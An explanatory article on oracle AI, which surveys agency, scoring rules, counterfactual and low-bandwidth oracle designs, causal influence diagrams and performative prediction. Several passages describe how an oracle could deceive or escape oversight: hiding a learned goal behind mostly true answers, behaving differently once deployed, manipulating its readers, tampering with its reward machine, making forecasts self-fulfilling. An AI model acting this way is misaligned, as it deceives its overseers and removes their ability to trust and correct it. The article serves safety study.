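# Oracle AI: systems that only answer questions, and how safe they are

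## What an oracle is, and what it means for a system not to be an agent

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that its designers intend to affect the world only through its answers to questions. People decide what to do with the answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, and writers on AI safety have regularly proposed the idea. It responds to the fear that a machine much more capable than people, with a goal that differs from what they want, might pursue that goal at their expense and resist attempts to stop it. An oracle seems to avoid this problem because it has no means of handling objects or spending money, and in some versions of the proposal it has no goals either. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, mention another advantage: researchers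 could ask a very capable oracle the technical questions they need to settle before they build anything that acts by itself.

Having no means of acting and having no goals are separate properties, though, since a prisoner with few means of acting still has goals, and a river has large effects without having any. Proposals for oracles have relied on one of these properties, and sometimes both, to make the system harmless.

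### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorts advanced AI systems into four types. An oracle only answers questions. Bostrom's example is the pocket calculator, which outperforms every human at arithmetic. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, as an industrial robot does when it welds a seam and stops. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly for long-range objectives. Automated trading systems, which buy and sell without asking for approval, are a modest existing example. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals, such as route-planning software that scores possible routes and displays the best. The robot and trading system examples come from a reader in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on these types.

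The types overlap. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks an oracle could be either a tool without goals or a rational agent constrained to act only by answering. Either way, a user would enter text and get text back. People who disagree about whether oracles are safe are often picturing different kinds.

The types also don't differ in what they could ultimately accomplish. The owner of a genie can order it to answer questions, and the owner of an oracle can ask it for blueprints and build what they describe. The types differ in how people hope to keep control. Grace suggests comparing them on two scales: how far the system acts on its own preferences, and how much say people continue to have in what it does. A system can be low on both, like one Grace imagines that constantly reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books, unsupervised and without trying to bring about any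 result.

### Agency in three parts

An agent is a system that selects its outputs because of the outcomes they will bring about. A chess engine, for example, plays a move because its search found that the move leads towards checkmate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, treats agency as a matter of degree, with a thermostat below the chess engine and a human being, who chooses goals and revises them over decades, above it. The thermostat ranks low because it does not select its output for the effect it will have. If it is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, each drop in temperature still makes it call for more heat, so the air conditioner runs and the room gets colder.

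*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the means of acting. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) illustrates their range: a scale can only display a weight, a chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A goal-directed system prefers one state of its surroundings to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is knowledge together with the ability to learn, remember and reason.

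Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs intelligence, goals and means of acting to escape human control dangerously, and that removing any one of the three would prevent most such risks. But an oracle with most of its intelligence removed would be like a calculator, safe but of limited use. Its means of acting can be reduced but not eliminated, because an oracle is useless if nobody listens to it, and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, even a system sealed inside an isolated computer still communicates with its operators. Its answers can be a considerable means of acting, for example when a head of government acts on them. The safety of a very capable oracle therefore has to depend heavily on the absence of goals. Scientist AI, the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, restricts both goals and means of acting because they hold that safety needs redundancy.

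Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes at length, thought that a capable system could not lack goals. Very few of the possible answers to a hard question are right, so to find one a system has to decide what to find out and which lines of thought to follow or drop. Yudkowsky considered this steering to be the pursuit of a goal already. He thought people overlook it because answering a question feels effortless to them. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time does not notice the watch, or the years of learning to read one. According to LessWrong's entry, one consequence is that an oracle might conclude that it should turn everything outside its box into computers, because more computing power would help it reach correct beliefs.

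The premise about steering is hard to deny, but the consequence follows only if the system searches over actions in the world as well as over candidate answers. A calculator hits a very small target among all possible numbers without ranking states of the world by how much hardware they contain. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against a system that plans its own research, because choosing what to find out next means choosing among actions.

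### Judging agency by behaviour or by internal structure

If an oracle's safety depends on its agency, we need a way to tell whether a given system has agency, and researchers disagree about where to look for it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines the two main approaches. The behavioural approach counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it is optimising for a particular goal predicts what it does. By this measure, a mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese in a maze is more goal-directed than one that wanders at random.

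A system's behaviour doesn't always show what its goal is, or whether it has one. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one determined to find a black hole. Even the ordinary mouse's behaviour may fit "get this cheese", "get any cheese" and "stop being hungry" equally well. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that every system with outputs can count as goal-directed under some description, so that even a rock can have the goal of rolling downhill. Some further principle is needed to separate the meaningful descriptions from the empty ones, such as whether the description helps anyone understand or predict the system.

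The alternative is to examine the system's internal workings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons why behaviour alone can mislead. A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, whatever its goals are, and a system with a bad goal may behave well as long as that helps it. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move step by step to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

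When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. The moves alone don't show whether the model had acquired some attraction to keys or just a habit from text in which keys are usually worth having. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that try to extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's own position and the goal's, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. This is evidence that the model represented its task internally. But the task came from the prompt, so the probe results don't show whether the model carries goals of its own from one task to the next.

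Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that inspecting a system's internals will settle the matter either. A probe for goals has to learn from examples that someone has already labeled as goal-directed or not, so it depends on that person's idea of a goal. They conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. They may well be right about goals in general, but the safety of an oracle depends on the narrower question of whether its answer would change if the question and the evidence stayed the same and only the consequences of giving a particular answer changed. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an article from LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit developing Scientist AI, uses a similar, minimal sense of "care", in which a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences in some way influence the outputs. Rewiring the thermostat was enough to show that it does not care in this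 sense. Such experiments are harder to run exhaustively on a large neural network, so much of the argument about oracles concerns training instead.

### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

Supervised learning adjusts a system so that its outputs match the labels in a fixed set of examples. A label is the answer attached to an example, usually by a person. For a spam filter, the examples are emails, each labeled "spam" or "not spam". The filter starts as a network of more or less random numbers. Given an email labeled "spam", it might output a probability of 0.6 that the email is spam. A formula called the loss expresses the mismatch as a single number. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label, which here is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The training program calculates which way to move each number in the network to reduce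 the loss, and moves each one slightly. On the same email the filter might now output 0.65, for a loss of about 0.43. The program repeats this over a great many emails, and then the filter's makers test it on emails that weren't used in training.

None of the adjustments made during training depend on what an output led to. The labels existed before the filter produced anything, so the loss for an output of 0.6 would still be 0.51 even if that output would have sent somebody's job offer to the junk folder.

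Reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to rewards for what its outputs lead to. Suppose a program writes subject lines for a shop's emails and earns a reward of 1 whenever a recipient opens the message. Training makes the lines that earned rewards more likely, without any label recording the correct line. If alarming people gets emails opened, training will favour alarming lines, though nobody asked for them. In the general form that Bengio and colleagues describe, the system learns to maximise expected future rewards, with later ones discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 three steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which can be worth a small loss now. Such training favours outputs for their effects, which is how an agent, by definition, selects its outputs.

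Supervised learning does not guarantee that a system has no preferences. Bengio and colleagues hold that a classifier trained with the plain logarithmic loss has no goal, but that it has a preference if its trainer gives one class double weight. Suppose that half of the emails with a certain wording are spam. Under the plain loss, the best output is 0.5. If errors on spam count twice, the best output becomes (2 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.5 + 0.5), or about 0.67, so the filter's output is biased towards "spam" even when the evidence is evenly balanced. This is a preference only in a limited sense, and the filter still takes no account of what its outputs cause. A system may acquire a fuller kind of preference from labels that record what people said or did in pursuit of their own goals, because in learning to reproduce the labels it may also learn to pursue those goals.

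The supervised systems that matter most for oracles include predictors, which are trained to give the probability of a statement or of the next piece of data. In LawZero's example, a predictor takes in the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. A language model in its first stage of training predicts the next piece of data. As Levine describes it, the model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word or word-fragment that might come next, and training raises the probabilities it gives to the ones that actually come next in real text. The text itself supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

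A learned selector is a system trained on labelled decisions to pick the option most likely to be labelled "best". Phone software that picks one photograph from a burst of twenty could work this way. People mark the best shot in each of many bursts, and the system learns from these marks to estimate the probability that people would mark a given shot. For a new burst, it computes this probability for each of the twenty shots, and ordinary code returns the shot with the highest. The system's standard for "best" comes from the people who marked the shots, and includes their mistakes. The system chooses a photograph without aiming at anything that will happen once the owner sees it.

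### Scoring a forecast

Whether a predictor reports its actual probability estimates depends on how it is scored. A proper scoring rule is one that gives a predictor the best expected score for reporting its actual estimate, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The standard example is squared error. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, and lower scores are better.

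Say the chance of rain really is 70%. A forecaster who reports 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it rains and by 0.7 if it stays dry, so the expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 1.0 costs nothing on the wet days and a full point on the dry ones, which comes to 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Exaggeration loses. The same holds for every other report. If the true probability is p and the report is q, the expected score is

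p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's report enters only through (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p.

Many rules that seem reasonable lack this property. If a rule scores the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, and the chance of rain is 0.7, a report of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42 while a report of 1.0 has 0.30. Training under that rule would teach a system to overstate its certainty. The logarithmic loss from the spam filter is proper, which is one reason to expect a well-trained predictor's probabilities to be meaningful. The proviso that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome is essential because the calculation treats p as fixed, which is a safe assumption for rain.

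### Three routes to harm

A system that only answers questions could still do harm in three ways. Its answer may be wrong, or someone may misuse a correct answer. Giving the answer may itself change the world. Or training may have left the system with a goal.

An oracle can give wrong answers for ordinary reasons, and they do the most damage when it gives them with great confidence to someone who cannot check them. Misuse, by contrast, gets worse as the oracle gets better. Bengio and colleagues list weapon design and tailored propaganda among the things a user might ask for. They also describe how a user could turn an oracle into an agent without altering it. The user asks what an agent would do next to reach some goal, has a script carry out the reply, then feeds the result back in and asks again. The potential for misuse is part of why Bostrom does not think an oracle is obviously safer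 than a sovereign, since much depends on the character of whoever gets to ask the questions.

An answer changes the world when people respond to it. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank, even if the oracle is honest and has no stake in the result. A forecaster that can influence events can also be accurate simply by making its predictions come true. In LawZero's example, a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. A scoring rule based only on accuracy would give the prediction full marks.

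A learned goal is one that a system acquires in training without any designer specifying it. LawZero warns in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that systems trained to imitate people and to optimise for outcomes can become goal-directed in ways their designers never intended. An oracle with such a goal could pursue it only through its answers, so it would choose them for their effect on the reader. Giving true and useful answers nine times out of ten might be its best way to hide a misleading tenth. Testing may not reveal such a goal. Bengio and colleagues describe cases in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and safety tests, but different behaviour once the system is in use. Knowing the reward is also not enough to predict a system's goals. Levine notes that systems trained on a reward often pursue something else, particularly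 in surroundings unlike those of training, and that a theory able to predict a system's goals from how it was trained would be an important advance in AI safety.

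## Two early designs for a question-answering superintelligence

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined whether an oracle would be a safe way to use an AI far more capable than people. They saw no strong reason to treat human intelligence as an upper limit for machines. Ensuring that a more capable system would have good goals had proved harder than researchers expected, and making an oracle safe looked easier. People can compare an oracle's answer with other evidence, ask again, or do nothing, whereas a trading system trades on its errors directly.

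The smaller problem is still difficult, because designers need a rule for scoring how accurate and informative an answer is. Suppose the manager of a dam asks whether it will hold through the winter. "It will hold unless it fails" is accurate but useless. A description of every crack in the concrete is also accurate, but too long for anyone to read. A plain "yes" could be accurate and still leave out that the spillway will flood a village. A good answer picks out the few true statements that matter to the person asking. The scoring rule therefore has to include much of what people care about, which designers had hoped to avoid specifying by building an oracle.

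The people asking the questions are also a weak point, because they have to judge the answers, and a system that understands people well could word its answers to influence their judgement. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered physical confinement insufficient and also looked at ways to change the system's motivations, including making it indifferent to whether anyone reads its answers.

Designers can use compensation to make an oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answer. Let s be the reward the oracle expects for a given answer if nobody reads it. The designers arrange for the oracle to receive s if somebody does read it, whatever the reader then does. If the probability that somebody reads the answer is r, the expected reward is (1 − r)s + rs = s, which depends only on how well the answer would score unread. The oracle therefore gains nothing by making its answer more likely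 to be read or by influencing what the reader does.

Their overall verdict was that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

### How far answers alone can move people

The worry about persuasion was largely speculative in 2012, but researchers can now measure how well AI systems persuade people through text alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The human experts had time to prepare and could win bonuses of £1,000.

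In the first two experiments, talking to an AI shifted people's attitudes by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with a control conversation. The AI beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points. Debaters who then practised against the AI, and saw what it would have said at key moments, still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

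Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people's views moved. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. This matters for an oracle because its readers are supposed to be a safeguard.

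When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This fading is less reassuring when people make a decision the same day and can't easily reverse it. The AI systems in these experiments were instructed to persuade, so the results show that a text channel is a powerful means of influence, but not whether a system tasked with answering questions would use it that way. Designers who want to rule this out need to remove any reward for influencing people.

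### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed two designs for using an oracle safely. They start from a deliberately pessimistic model, in which the oracle is an arbitrarily intelligent agent that maximises its reward. At least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release, which would bring it the highest reward available, so it will always give such an answer. They reason that a design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe for weaker systems.

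Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to manipulate people, but if it never received a reward, it would also have no motive to answer correctly. The first design, the counterfactual oracle, addresses this by hiding a small, random share of the answers and rewarding accuracy only on those.

Suppose people ask about a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months' time. The oracle outputs a number, o. A random device then decides whether to hide the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call the erasure event, E. Usually it doesn't. The oracle then gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read o. If an erasure does occur, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores the number, waits three months, looks up the real price and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The reward is

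R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule.

Episodes without an erasure contribute nothing, so the expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score when one happens. The oracle's answer can affect only the second factor, provided it has no influence over the random device. Take S to be −(F − o)², which is squared error with a minus sign so that higher is better. Write m for the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The expected score after an erasure is then

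−(o − m)² − Var(F | E),

where the last term is the variance of F in those cases. Since nobody has read o, it can't change either m or the variance. The oracle does best by making the first term zero, so it reports o = m, its honest forecast for a world in which its answer never appears.

The same holds for scoring rules other than squared error. Armstrong and O'Rourke construct them from any strictly convex curve g by setting S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). The expected score for reporting o is the height at m of the tangent to the curve at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the score is highest when o equals m. Choosing g(o) = o² gives squared error, apart from a term that the oracle can't influence.

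If g is also increasing, the oracle can name the most likely of several outcomes and state its probability. Honestly stating a probability p earns an expected score of g(p). If three election candidates have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and g(o) = o², the expected scores for naming them are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 respectively, so the oracle names the favourite.

With the flat zero, the design is safe only if the oracle cannot influence the random device. Under −(F − o)² a score is never above zero, so an erasure can only lower the oracle's reward, and an oracle able to influence the device would prevent erasures. If the scoring rule instead gave +1 for a correct answer, a good forecaster would try to cause erasures. Replacing the flat zero with the compensating amount s would remove both motives.

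### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual oracle on a toy problem, using a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If the forecast is public, investors and customers respond to it, and the company makes 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast profit. The network learns only from episodes in which its forecast is erased before anyone sees it.

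Company 20 has an undisturbed profit of 6. After training, the oracle forecasts 6, which is correct if nobody reads it. Once people do, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, and the forecast turns out too low by 1.8. A forecast p that remained true after publication would have to satisfy

p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p.

This gives 0.4p = 4.2, so p = 10.5. This forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it stays accurate after it is announced. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts could get a perfect score by saying 10.5, even though the company would have made only 6 if the oracle had said nothing.

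In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. With a perfectly trained network, each published forecast is too low by 30% of the undisturbed profit, so the average squared error across the 26 companies is about 19. The researchers wrote the market's reaction into the simulation, and a network this small could not have manipulated anyone. The experiment therefore illustrates the loss of accuracy the design causes, and the case for its safety depends on the mathematics.

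Whether this drawback matters depends on why someone is asking. An investor who wants to know what a company will earn after a famous forecast gets the wrong number. The design works better for a plant manager who asks how likely a boiler is to fail this year. An answer of 30% means a 30% chance of failure if nobody receives the warning, which is what the manager needs to know when deciding whether to pay for repairs. An oracle rewarded for accurately predicting what happens after its warnings would have a harder task, because a successful warning makes the failure it forecast less likely.

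Some counterfactual worlds are stranger than this. If a central bank publishes the oracle's inflation forecast every month, an erasure means that one month's forecast fails to appear, without explanation. Markets may react to its absence, and the oracle's answer will then describe an economy in which they have reacted. The theory of forecasts that affect their own outcomes covers alternatives, including forecasts that aim for a fixed point.

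### Separating the incentive from the ability

Researchers at DeepMind analysed the counterfactual oracle with causal influence diagrams, which represent a system's decision, its reward and other relevant variables as points, and causal influences as arrows. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to control a variable if being able to set that variable would let it get more reward than its best strategy otherwise would. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows still leads from the variable to the reward after every arrow that brings useless information to the decision is deleted.

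For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from its answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer proves correct. The first arrow gives the oracle a way to influence the world, and the second gives it an incentive to do so.

Everitt and colleagues describe the counterfactual oracle as tossing a biased coin to choose between two modes. In read mode, people see the answer but the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads to the reward and the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. In reward mode, nobody sees the answer, so no arrow leads from it to the world. The oracle would still benefit if the share price moved towards its forecast, but its forecast can't move the price.

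A second paper from DeepMind, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), draws the design differently. Its diagram contains two copies of the world, the actual one, where people read the answer, and a counterfactual one, where nobody does. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy, so there is no path from the actual world to the reward.

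*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) generalises this approach. A machine learning system builds a model of a world that deliberately differs from the real one. A planner finds the action that would work best in the modelled world, then performs it in the real one. Holtman introduces counterfactuals with a game in which a player throws two dice and adds the numbers. Putting a six on every face of one die, and changing nothing else, creates a counterfactual game with its own probabilities. The method yields designs including an emergency stop button and a counterfactual oracle. Holtman builds the counterfactual into the model that the system plans with, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke create it physically by hiding some answers.

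Conclusions drawn from diagrams like these depend on the arrows being right. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention the video game *Super Mario*, where a certain sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code. A player could in principle use this to change the score, but hardly anyone drawing a diagram of the game would think to include that influence. Similarly, the claim that a counterfactual oracle never has both the incentive and the ability at once assumes that a hidden answer affects nothing except its own score.

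### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The oracle picks from a list that its designers believe contains nothing dangerous. In the extreme case the list is just "yes" and "no". A more permissive version would allow any message shorter than the designers' estimate of the shortest harmful one, although it is hard to see how they could be very confident in that estimate.

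The persuasion experiments offer some support for limiting how much a system can say. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI that wrote messages of about 55 words, down from 294, and took about as long to reply as a person. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and its effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points, roughly to the level of the coached debaters. But it still moved people by around 10 points. A low-bandwidth oracle is far more restricted, since choosing one item from a list of 32 conveys only five bits of information, the equivalent of five yes-or-no answers.

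The reward for a low-bandwidth oracle depends on what happens after people have acted on its answer. Suppose the list contains five companies and the question is which share will do best over the coming week. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the reward is 1 if the chosen company comes first and 0 if it comes last, with equal steps in between, so the reward for second place is 0.75. The oracle must optimize only for the reward for its current answer. If it also optimized for later rewards, it might give a series of answers that were individually harmless but dangerous together.

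Because people always see the answer, the oracle can still make its own prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". A question has this property if the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best one to give after accounting for the effects of giving it.

Suppose three shares would rise by 4%, 3% and 1% if the oracle gave no answer, and that naming a share adds half a percentage point to its rise. Naming the second share brings it to 3.5%, which is still behind the first, so only the first answer earns the full reward and the question is top answer preserving. If naming a share adds five points, however, even the third would rise by 6% and overtake the others. Any of the three answers would then come true and earn the full reward, so the oracle would be deciding the outcome instead of forecasting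 it. The scoring gives it no reason to prefer the first share, so its choice could depend on something its designers never considered.

A short list of allowed answers also does little to protect against ordinary errors. Even if the oracle can answer only yes or no, a wrong "yes" about whether a drug is safe could hurt a lot of people.

### Questions that are hard to score

The counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can score after the event. Share prices are easy to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the harder example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if people test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, so that the system has a result to score. For some questions no test is practical. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that judging an answer about the best way to solve climate change might mean following its advice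 for a century, which is too slow for training and very harmful if the advice is bad.

They describe debate as one possible way round this. Two systems propose answers and criticise each other's, and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. The user no longer has to wait a hundred years, but the systems are now rewarded directly for persuading a person, which the counterfactual oracle was meant to avoid. Debate is safer than a single persuasive system only to the extent that flaws in a bad answer are easier to find than to hide.

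The low-bandwidth oracle can answer vaguer questions because people can score its answers. To find the most promising of many research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. People can judge "better" entirely subjectively. This makes the design more useful, but it also brings back the problem that people can be influenced. Judges who know which project the oracle chose may favour it, so they would need to assess the two without knowing.

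The two designs also differ in how much feedback they can learn from. A low-bandwidth oracle gets a score for every answer. A counterfactual oracle gets one only when its answer is erased, so at an erasure rate of 1%, a thousand questions produce about ten scores. If the questions are about prices three months ahead, each score takes three months to arrive. A higher erasure rate speeds up learning but withholds more answers from the people who asked for them. People will also be most tempted to look at the hidden answer, or find another way to get it, when the question is urgent.

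### Running several oracles at once

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, though this is an obvious way to get the missing answer. If the first oracle can anticipate that people will do this, it will forecast a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer. People wanted a forecast for a world that neither oracle has influenced.

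The problem can arise even when nobody asks twice. Suppose two banks each run a counterfactual oracle on company 20 from the profits experiment, and each hides a random 1% of its forecasts, independently of the other. When the first bank hides a forecast, the public will almost always still see the second bank's. If the second oracle's forecast is 6, the company makes 7.8, and the first oracle learns to forecast about 7.8. The second oracle's hidden forecasts are then scored when the public has seen the first oracle's forecast of 7.8, so it learns to forecast nearly 9. Both forecasts keep rising until they settle at about 10.4, almost the same as the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5. The design loses nearly all its benefit even though each oracle follows the rules. The banks could prevent this by always hiding their forecasts at the same time, but they would have to know about each other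 and cooperate.

The danger with low-bandwidth oracles is that separate answers may combine into one message. Suppose designers trust messages of up to five bits, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. But 32 harmless messages can form 1,024 pairs, and nobody has checked that the pairs are harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they ask the second.

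### How different is this from ordinary training?

A forecaster trained on historical data already has some of the protection that erasures provide, since its forecasts can't affect events that happened before it made them. In a 2019 AI Alignment Forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai argued that the counterfactual oracle is ordinary supervised learning with certain precautions. The oracle must not influence the correct labels, so its answer stays hidden until the loss is computed. Training continues while the system is in use, which lets it adapt as the world changes. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether to use the episode for training, and an erasure means that the draw has picked that episode.

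A system trained on a fixed set of historical examples might behave well in training and badly in use if it could tell which was which. A counterfactual oracle has to answer before the random draw, so it has no way to tell as long as it can't predict the result. Wei Dai credits this argument to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had proposed the same scheme for training a system to imitate human judgement. When the draw picks an episode, a person answers the question independently and the system learns from the comparison. This allows training on questions that have no measurable outcome, but the system learns what a person would say, including the person's mistakes.

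The protection is statistical, so it can miss rare failures. If an oracle gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 episodes and 1% of episodes are drawn for training, such an answer will come up in training about once in a million episodes. By then people will probably have read about 99 other disastrous answers.

Wei Dai thought it was wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to describe their designs as safe and useful, because several problems remain. An oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI will one day control its training signal, and start giving answers that suit that future controller. An oracle that predicts human behaviour only approximately might predict something like a person with different values. Training might also teach the oracle a goal other than scoring well on the current question.

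The discussion below the post was mostly about this last problem. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the loss comes from a physical machine, and that designers who rely on making the machine hard to tamper with are still running a system that looks for ways to harm them. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its loss, would not optimise for tampering. He thought the real question was what goals the trained system ends up with.

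Wei Dai then compared two systems that training might produce. One tries to make its answer match the correct label, and the other tries to make the grading machine report a low loss. They behave identically until one has a chance to tamper with the machine, so training can't distinguish them. Wei Dai at first thought the first system was safe, but then noticed that it too could get a perfect match by changing the label. A safe oracle would have to behave as if it had no influence over the label even when it did, and Wei Dai thought this was a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce. LawZero's later proposal, consequence-invariant training, addresses the same difficulty.

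The participants also disagreed about whether an oracle would optimise only for the current episode. Ofer, a commenter, imagined a training method that scrambles the whole network after every failure and leaves it unchanged after every success. Over a very long run, the surviving networks would tend to be ones whose behaviour also makes future episodes go well, even though the method checks only the current one. Wei Dai pointed out that gradient descent, by contrast, pushes a network away from sacrificing current accuracy for a later advantage. Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise roughly for each episode separately.

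Evan Hubinger, also an AI safety researcher, was less confident. In the real world, what a system does in one episode can affect the next, and Hubinger thought a system that had learned to plan ahead within an episode might naturally keep planning past its end. The 2019 discussion produced arguments on this point but no experiments. The low-bandwidth oracle's safety depends on the system not caring about later episodes, even more directly than the counterfactual oracle's does, because people read everything it says. If it did care about later episodes, it could spread a harmful message over many short answers.

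## A forecaster whose answers change what it forecasts

The counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone who reads the answer knows this premise is false. The alternative is to forecast what would happen if people read the answer and reacted to it.

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a prediction of the fastest driving route, which becomes wrong when so many drivers follow it that the route gets congested. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing one can make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a correct public forecast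 does exist if people's reactions vary smoothly with it. On a graph of the resulting probability against the announced probability, the curve starts at or above zero and ends at or below one, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, called a fixed point, where the two probabilities are equal.

So a correct forecast often exists. But there may be several, and an oracle that aims for the best score may give none of them.

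### A bank run with three fixed points

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2.

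The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points. If the newspaper announces a 10% chance of a run, the chance is 10%, and the same holds for 60% and 90%. Any other forecast becomes wrong once it is announced. If the newspaper announces 30%, the chance is about 25%, and if it announces 70%, the chance is about 72%.

The forecaster's score follows the quadratic rule, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 minus twice the squared error, so higher is better. The expected score is

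1 − 2(f(p) − p)² − 2f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first penalty is for inaccuracy. The second is for unpredictability, and it is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening. A rain forecaster can't reduce the second penalty, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather, but the newspaper's forecaster can reduce it by making the outcome more certain.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
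|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.013 | 0.149 | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
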